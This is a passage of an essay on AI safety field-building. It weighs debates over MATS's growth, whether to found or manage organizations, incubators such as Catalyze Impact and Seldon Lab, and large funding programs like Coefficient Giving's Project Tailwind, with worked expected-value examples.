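MATS took all three complaints seriously. On jobs, it replied that three former participants had already started teams or organizations, including Apollo, that could hire others. New organizations can therefore relieve one problem caused by fast growth. To discourage deference, MATS required every participant to write a research plan explaining which danger the project addressed and how it would help. It also paid much less than an industry internship, to deter people who were mainly interested in an AI career.

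By 2025 Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. Training programs and funders can keep their standards high, and forums can hide weak posts. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, so newcomers won't necessarily lower the average. Even if they do, the total amount of good work may rise. If 100 researchers each produce 10 units of good work and another 100 join who produce 5 each, the average falls to 7.5 but the total grows from 1,000 to 1,500.

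This calculation assumes that the newcomers don't make the first 100 less productive. Habryka thought they would. He argued that people rejected by a program stay around, learn what its selectors look for and imitate it, which makes interviews, references and test scores less informative. Another commenter brought up "Eternal September", the moment in 1993 when new users began joining an online discussion network faster than the old ones could teach them its customs. They also noted that sorting applications takes up skilled people's time, and that beginners learn mostly from their peers, so weaker local groups would later mean weaker applicants to programs like MATS.

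Kidd and Habryka then disagreed about whether this had already happened at MATS. Habryka said the typical participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of recent ones couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. A participant in both the fourth and eighth programs thought quality had declined slightly, though the fourth had more very incompetent people. They met some people in the eighth who had never thought much about the danger, but believed most were very concerned.

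Kidd and Habryka may have been judging different abilities. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run experiments well and cared less about whether they knew the strategic arguments. Technical skill may be enough for an employee whose supervisor chooses the project, but a founder has to choose it. So even if Kidd is right about graduates' technical skill, Habryka's complaint is a reason to be selective about which of them to encourage to start an organization.

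A related argument is that a few exceptional researchers do most of the good and will find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replied that nobody can reliably identify these researchers in advance, and that they achieve more with a team. MATS compared applications with mentors' later ratings, and the results support his first point.

### Research ideas and mentors

Some people think AI safety needs good research plans and experienced people to direct them more than it needs new organizations. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to lead research by doing it. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, or take on projects that established groups had no time for. Many of the best mentors, he said, had comfortable jobs at big AI companies and little reason to teach newcomers. He thought plenty of fairly junior people could mentor well, and that new organizations would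 give them somewhere to start.

*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo from four months earlier, came closer to the objection. Kidd thought the main shortage was of "research leads", people who understand a danger well enough to choose a useful project and adjust it as AI changes. Engineers and research assistants are much easier to find and train. Redwood had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers. When one such lead joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long had a hiring freeze, the institute immediately hired five more people, adding six jobs to the field without a new organization.

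Figures in Kidd's 2025 post complicate the claim that mentors are the scarcest resource. Applications to MATS from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and those from would-be fellows by 1.8, while the number of working researchers grew by only 1.25. If mentors were scarcest, one would expect their applications to grow more slowly than the fellows'. But not every applicant would be a good mentor. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 and only 27% for winter 2026, partly because a committee of experts chose among them.

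Kidd wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 1.25 times a year, it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would take 1.33 times a year, a modest acceleration, but hundredfold growth would take 1.78 times, almost as fast as the rise in applications. Kidd said training programs and founders were the main constraint. He also declared a conflict of interest, described the post as a set of "hot takes", and credited ChatGPT as his coauthor.

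Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, also wanted more good founders, but advised against urging junior people to become founders. Unlike a new employee, a founder has no manager to ask, must keep deciding what is most valuable, and may never find out that the answer was wrong. He expected most attempts to start an interpretability organization to fail, and struggled to think of a successful safety group without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked about Apollo, a reply named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, but another commenter could find no earlier AI safety work on his résumé. Apollo may therefore be an exception to the pattern Nanda described.

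Kidd reminded Nanda that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. Kidd also thought that a healthy startup scene contains many small companies that will fail. That is true where customers decide which companies survive. But another commenter pointed out that safety nonprofits answer mainly to funders, AI companies and local ideas of prestige, so an ambitious founder may drift toward whatever those reward.

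Another critic thought the usual help for founders made this worse. The critic argued that circulating a pitch, asking for feedback and applying to an incubator all favor ideas that people already like, so founders start a fifth company testing AI models instead of working on a problem everyone has missed. Kidd replied that only three or four decent-sized organizations tested models for safety, far too few for so many models and dangers. He also thought that asking around was a good way to find gaps.

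### Managing instead of founding

Anyone who could found an organization could probably also manage part of an existing one, and one reader of Hobbhahn's post guessed that most would do more good that way. The reader noted that big companies tend to grow by about the same percentage as small ones, so they create more jobs. An organization of 100 people that grows by a quarter adds 25 jobs, five times as many as a group of five that doubles.

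Hobbhahn agreed that founding an organization was the wrong choice for most people. But he said existing safety groups were hiring so slowly that a founder could build a team faster, and that some people had plans no existing group would adopt. Another commenter, who had once preferred expanding existing groups, had asked several such groups why they didn't hire more people. The main reason seemed to be that growth was harder than it looked. Large organizations take longer to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of all the others.

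Others opposed creating more independent organizations. One commenter argued that each one was another place where dangerous information could leak or someone could act rashly alone. The commenter proposed making new groups subordinate to established ones. This would reduce the unilateralist's curse, but it would let the leaders of a few established groups decide what anyone could try.

The two jobs also differ in counterfactual impact. If a manager does 10 units of good and the next-best candidate would have done 8, taking the job adds 2. A founder whose group does 4 units adds all 4 if nobody else would have started it. Founding can therefore be the better choice even when the manager's job looks more than twice as valuable. But if good managers are as scarce as Kidd's account of Redwood suggests, the next-best candidate may do only 3 units of good, or the post may stay empty. Taking the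 manager's job would then add 7 or 10 units, more than founding would.

### Growth that is hard to reverse

Kidd claimed that grantmakers had "(sometimes deliberately) throttled the growth" of young organizations. He accepted that this could be right in some cases but thought it made founders doubt that anyone would support an ambitious project. He named no grantmaker or organization. Cotra's comment partly supports him, since she confirmed that Open Philanthropy held new organizations to a higher standard, but she gave at least as much weight to its lack of staff.

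Kidd added that the leading AI companies had meanwhile grown two- to threefold a year without worrying about dilution. Habryka answered that their growth had been bad for the world and was not an example to follow. Kidd agreed that the growth was bad, but thought it was also bad for safety research to fall behind.

It's easier for funders to hold back growth and allow it later than to shrink a field that has grown too fast. Kidd suggested cutting grants as a last resort. Habryka replied that people who have built their identity around a field will fight to stay in it, and compared them to the many people connected with elite universities who press for easier admission and better grades. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standards with every program for four years and had felt little pressure from the people it rejected. But MATS was growing during those years, and nobody has yet tried to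 shrink the whole field.

A single organization is relatively easy to undo. Hobbhahn recommended that two to five people work together for six months on temporary funding, and part on good terms if the work doesn't go well. He considered Redwood mostly a success, even though it had expanded and then cut back, because it had trained many talented researchers.

How much caution founders need also depends on what they plan to do. One commenter made much the same point as Kulveit's about anti-unicorns, arguing that AI safety founders should avoid risk. Kidd thought most safety startups would struggle to do significant harm, because so much of the economy was already pushing AI forward. His exceptions were a new company building frontier models and a "toxic advocacy org". The engineer couldn't afford to start a frontier company, but a policy group that alienates legislators would come close to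 being a toxic advocacy org. She therefore has more reason than most founders to begin with the kind of six-month trial Hobbhahn describes.

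## Incubators and funding for new AI safety organizations since 2023

An incubator helps people who want to start an organization find partners and make a plan, and it funds them or introduces them to funders. AI safety had few such programs when Hobbhahn called for more founders in 2023. Around that time, three entrepreneurs were raising money for one called Catalyze Impact. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave them $15,000 and wrote that he saw nobody else ready to do it.

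### How Catalyze Impact works

Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* requested $635,000 to bring up to 20 people to London, some of them researchers with an idea for an organization and others generalists with about two years of project management experience. A panel of outside experts with differing opinions would judge the research plans. Catalyze raised about $130,000 and ran an adjusted version of the program between November 2024 and February 2025.

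Catalyze Impact's call for applicants, *AI Safety Incubation Program*, describes two phases. In the first, participants worked on projects together online to find a suitable co-founder. Pairs moved on to the second phase if they wanted to continue and Catalyze approved. They spent January in London setting up their organizations, with access to mentors and a stipend if they asked for one. Catalyze also introduced them to possible backers through its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, which is for donors who can give at least $15,000 a year and investors who can invest at least $20,000.

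An incubator can learn much more about a founder than a grantmaker usually does. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had roughly three hours per application, while Catalyze could watch people work for weeks before inviting them to London. If the engineer was careless or hard to work with, Catalyze's staff would probably notice before she met anyone in government, and she would have lost only a few weeks.

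Catalyze's proposal lists what could go wrong. The founders thought it fairly likely that many of the new groups would have little impact, and unlikely that some would speed up AI. To guard against speeding up AI, they planned to choose people who care about safety, help them write charters that make it legally harder to change their goals, and help them vet investors and board members. Kidd shared this worry and suggested recruiting an adviser with experience judging research that can serve both safety and capabilities.

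These precautions mostly address founders who might stop caring about safety. They do little about founders who care a great deal but are mistaken, which was the main subject of the career advice. The list also leaves out political and reputational damage. That was reasonable for a program meant for technical research groups, but the first cohort also included More Light, which protects insiders who speak out against leading AI companies and wants to use legal pressure to win reforms. A group like that could do a lot of good or harm even if its founder's goals stayed the same.

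### What became of the first eleven groups

Catalyze reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people applied to the pilot and eleven organizations came out of it. Their work varies. According to Catalyze's introduction to the cohort, Luthien turns research on controlling untrustworthy AI into working software, while Netholabs records the brain activity of mice as a step toward simulating whole brains.

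Participants in Catalyze's program said it had made their organization possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. At the end, 85% thought their time in the program was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. These answers are probably generous, because participants were rating people who had just helped them and might introduce them to more donors. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, but Catalyze does not appear to have published one.

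Co-founder matching seems to have gone less well. Catalyze had hoped at least three in five participants would find a partner they still worked with four months after the program, but at least seven of the eleven groups listed only one founder. Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, were building tools to automate safety research and soon began working together as Coordinal Research.

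Catalyze had also hoped that at least 30% of the groups, or four of the eleven, would each raise more than $1 million within a year. The three it later singled out as promising had raised much less from Catalyze's donors: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal, and $15,000 for Wiser Human, which tests safeguards on AI agents. Several groups were also looking for money elsewhere, so some may have raised more in total.

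Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these organizations still exist. Luthien was active in April 2026, when it presented at a demo day held by Seldon Lab, another program. Coordinal has probably closed, since the online directory *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* lists a May 2026 article by Mehta called "Coordinal: A Postmortem". A closure alone belongs in the "failure" row of the engineer's table, not the "harm" row.

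It is also hard to say how much credit an incubator deserves. TamperSec, which makes tamper-detecting boxes for AI hardware, was already working full time in September 2024, before Catalyze's program began, and it also had help from three other organizations. Adding up the programs' results would count some groups twice, such as Luthien, which went through both Catalyze and Seldon.

### Other incubators

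Seldon invests in for-profit companies that sell AI security and ways of checking AI systems. Its first group of companies raised more than $10 million and won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. When a commenter asked what would have happened without Seldon, its co-founder Esben Kran claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of the total. Kran also said Seldon had made one company's funding round possible and had blocked an investor who might have ruined an important mission. Seldon's list of risks includes companies drifting away from safety, but the worst result it describes is that they would do less good.

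Entrepreneurs First, an investor that helps people start companies, ran a program called def/acc ("defensive acceleration"). Clifford (2024), in *Introducing def/acc at EF*, invited founders to build technology that protects people from pandemics, cyberattacks and powerful AI, and called such technology "close to a free lunch". Chris_Leong, in an earlier version of *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, was less enthusiastic. The program's startups might include makers of autonomous weapons or medical software, which generally wouldn't increase the risk of human extinction but might not reduce it either. Autonomous weapons could also do great harm short of extinction.

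The investment firm Fifty Years runs 5050 AI, which helps researchers decide whether to become founders. Participants get weekly workshops and mentors, and one question they work through is whether they are the right person for their idea. Halcyon Futures instead looks for people who are already accomplished. Its founder, Mike McCormick, was previously a partner at a venture capital firm with more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

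Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, now requires founders to be further along than it once did. The Constellation Incubator accepted people who did not yet have an idea. The new Founders Residency accepts only founders who have settled on a plan and tested it with people who know the area, and it asks for references. Constellation says people still exploring ideas already have plenty of support. Among these programs, the residency comes closest to the 80,000 Hours rule about consulting informed people first, though the requirements seem meant more to find strong plans than to catch harmful ones.

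| Program | Whom it takes | Money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | People looking for a co-founder or a plan | Stipend on request, introductions to donors | 11 groups in the pilot |
| Seldon Lab | For-profit security teams | Investment | First batch raised over $10 million; six teams in the second |
| Halcyon Futures | Accomplished leaders | Grants and investment | Over 20 organizations and companies, which raised over $300 million |
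| Constellation Founders Residency | Three to six teams with a tested plan | None, but introductions to funders | First cohort starts in January 2027 |
| def/acc | Individuals and a few existing teams | 12-week stipend, then $125,000 for 8% of the company and $125,000 on later terms | Ran in 2024; TamperSec took part |
| 5050 AI | Researchers considering a startup | None | 78 companies from all 5050 programs |

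The Halcyon figures come from McCormick's profile in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, and the 5050 figure comes from Fifty Years' *Build an Aligned AI Future*. Halcyon's total is by far the largest, but investors might have backed such experienced people anyway. Most of 5050's 78 companies probably have nothing to do with AI safety, because 5050 only recently began to focus on it.

None of these programs obviously fits the engineer's policy group. Talos Network is testing an incubator for new AI policy organizations, but only in Europe. If the test succeeds, the incubator will found groups in the area that 80,000 Hours considered perhaps the riskiest of all, so unlike a program for technical researchers, it will need a way to judge political harm.

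### Why Charity Entrepreneurship stayed out

Charity Entrepreneurship, the movement's main incubator, had years of experience in choosing ideas and founders. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, had reached roughly the top 3% of its more than 1,000 applicants. When someone asked why Charity Entrepreneurship didn't found AI safety groups, a staff member replied that money was not the obstacle, since people had offered to fund such work many times. Nobody on the staff considered AI the most important cause, mostly because they doubted how much anyone can know about the risks from AI.

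Charity Entrepreneurship stayed out of AI safety because of poor feedback, not because it feared founding something harmful. That reason is still related to the warnings, since poor feedback makes it hard to tell whether a problem is real and whether a project is making it worse. The reply also recommended a retrospective on the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, an earlier attempt to incubate groups concerned with the long-term future. Chris_Leong's directory lists that project as defunct. Charity Entrepreneurship does not appear to have started an AI safety program since.

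Kidd had reservations about Catalyze, among them that two of its three founders had little experience starting or growing organizations and that nobody on the core team had made many AI safety grants.

### From calls for research to a call for founders

Ajeya Cotra put off an open call in 2023. Open Philanthropy later issued one, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), in response to the danger that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a separate call on AI governance, was open to individuals and organizations worldwide until January 2026. Both calls relied on applicants to propose projects.

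In late 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would make the arrival of transformative AI go better still had no significant project behind them. For example, the field needed better tools for verifying AI treaties, better incident reporting systems, and policy groups in countries that others had neglected. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted to do more "active grantmaking", in which its staff identify a missing organization, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money. It had done this several times and thought the results were good, but this approach takes far more staff time than judging applications.

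Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, extends this search to the public. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and medicine, which has trial regulators. It says AI had nothing similar until recently and still has "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving is recruiting talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. Each idea in *Build something important*, its list of suggested initiatives, has a grantmaker who wants to fund it, though founders can also propose their own.

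Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization, and eventually $200 million or more. They can ask for the second-stage funding after only three months if the first stage is going well.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists many kinds of experience, any one of which counts in an applicant's favor, including machine learning research, security work, auditing, and having started or expanded an organization. There is no minimum number of years in AI safety. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders first talk to people who might already be working on the problem, because they may do better to join them. It discourages people who can't commit considerable time over several years. It does not ask founders to consider whether their project could do harm.

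The omission is surprising because the same page warns founders that they will get little feedback, that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions, and that success is nearly impossible to measure. Coefficient Giving presents these as difficulties for a founder to overcome, whereas 80,000 Hours used almost the same list to identify the fields where newcomers should be most careful. Coefficient Giving's general policy is to look for projects whose worst case is acceptable, and its grantmakers may still ask about harm when they meet the strongest applicants. But a founder who relied on this page would have no reason to prepare for that question.

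### Who gets the money

The largest grant so far has gone to Resolution, a new research group led by Geoffrey Irving, who has a long record. According to the group's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will receive $108 million unconditionally and another $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation, about as long as some incubators spend testing whether two people can work together. Coefficient Giving is the group's only funder for now.

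Resolution's one grant is over four and a half times the total that the LTFF gave away over its lifetime, in grants averaging about $43,000. EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and expects most of the fund's grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

Resolution's grant would pay for 6,400 such pilots. That difference in size doesn't mean Coefficient Giving chose badly, because nobody could find that many pilots worth funding, and Resolution has to compete with AI companies for researchers and buy a lot of computing power. But even a small share of a grant this large would make an enormous difference to new organizations. Five percent of it would be eight times the Transformative AI Fund's starting money.

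Other records show the same pattern. The Catalyze groups whose first donations are public received between $15,000 and $190,000, while Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians started with $10 million. Project Tailwind could change this, but Coefficient Giving especially has in mind people who now work at leading AI companies, who would be new to founding organizations but not to AI. No Tailwind grants appear to have been announced yet, so it is not yet known whether people without that background will receive any.

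The engineer may be asking for too little. If she needs $120,000 for a first year, that is below both Tailwind's minimum and the $250,000 minimum of the funders Constellation can introduce her to. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, about a public database of projects seeking money, describes the same gap, saying that the big funders suit large grants, repeat grantees and people they already know. She might do better abroad. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in 2026, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The Transformative AI Fund is still the most likely source of money for a small policy group in Washington.

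### Whether the new programs refute the old warnings

The people who now encourage founders mostly argue that circumstances have changed. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It also thinks money that organizations receive now is worth more than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan, and transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

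More money weakens the warning about resource diversion, because a founder who gets $200,000 is less likely to be taking it from a better project. But more money doesn't reduce the risk that she will be tactless with legislators, and it makes bad plans easier to fund.

Shorter timelines mainly affect the advice to spend years gaining experience first. Suppose the engineer's group would be worth +4 for each year it operates before transformative AI arrives, or +8 if she first spent three years at an established organization. With 20 years left, starting now is worth 80 and waiting is worth 136. With five years left, starting now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 16. Starting now and waiting are worth the same if there are six years left.

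But suppose her group would do more harm than good without that experience, and would be worth −2 a year. Then starting now is a mistake, however little time is left. Short timelines are a reason to hurry with a project that is already worth starting, but they also leave less time to repair any damage.

Some people who want more AI safety organizations object to founding them quickly. One commenter supported Catalyze's plan but warned that a program to create safety groups might not improve things, even if the world needs many more good ones. The commenter expected that if founding became easier, people would mostly start the kinds of groups that were already easy to start. The commenter also thought that expecting a concrete plan within a few months discourages neglected ideas, and that people exploring something new need almost guaranteed support for at least two years. Tailwind's first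 stage is shorter than that, lasting at most 18 months. Catalyze planned to judge research proposals partly on whether they had a clear path to impact, which a new idea often lacks.

This criticism is more about lost opportunities than accidents, which were the subject of the early warnings. No group from these incubators appears to have been publicly accused of serious harm. The Center for AI Policy, the recent group most like the engineer's, closed for lack of money, and neither of the funders whose reasons are public called it harmful.

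That record is encouraging but very short. If each of Catalyze's eleven groups had a 10% chance of doing harm, there would be a 31% chance that none of them did. At 17%, roughly the level at which the engineer's project stops being worthwhile, the chance would still be 13%. It would take 17 harmless groups to rule out a rate that high at the usual 5% significance level, and only if someone would have noticed the harm. A research group that publishes a misleading safety test, or a policy group that loses a legislator's trust, might do damage for years before anyone connected it to the program that helped it start.
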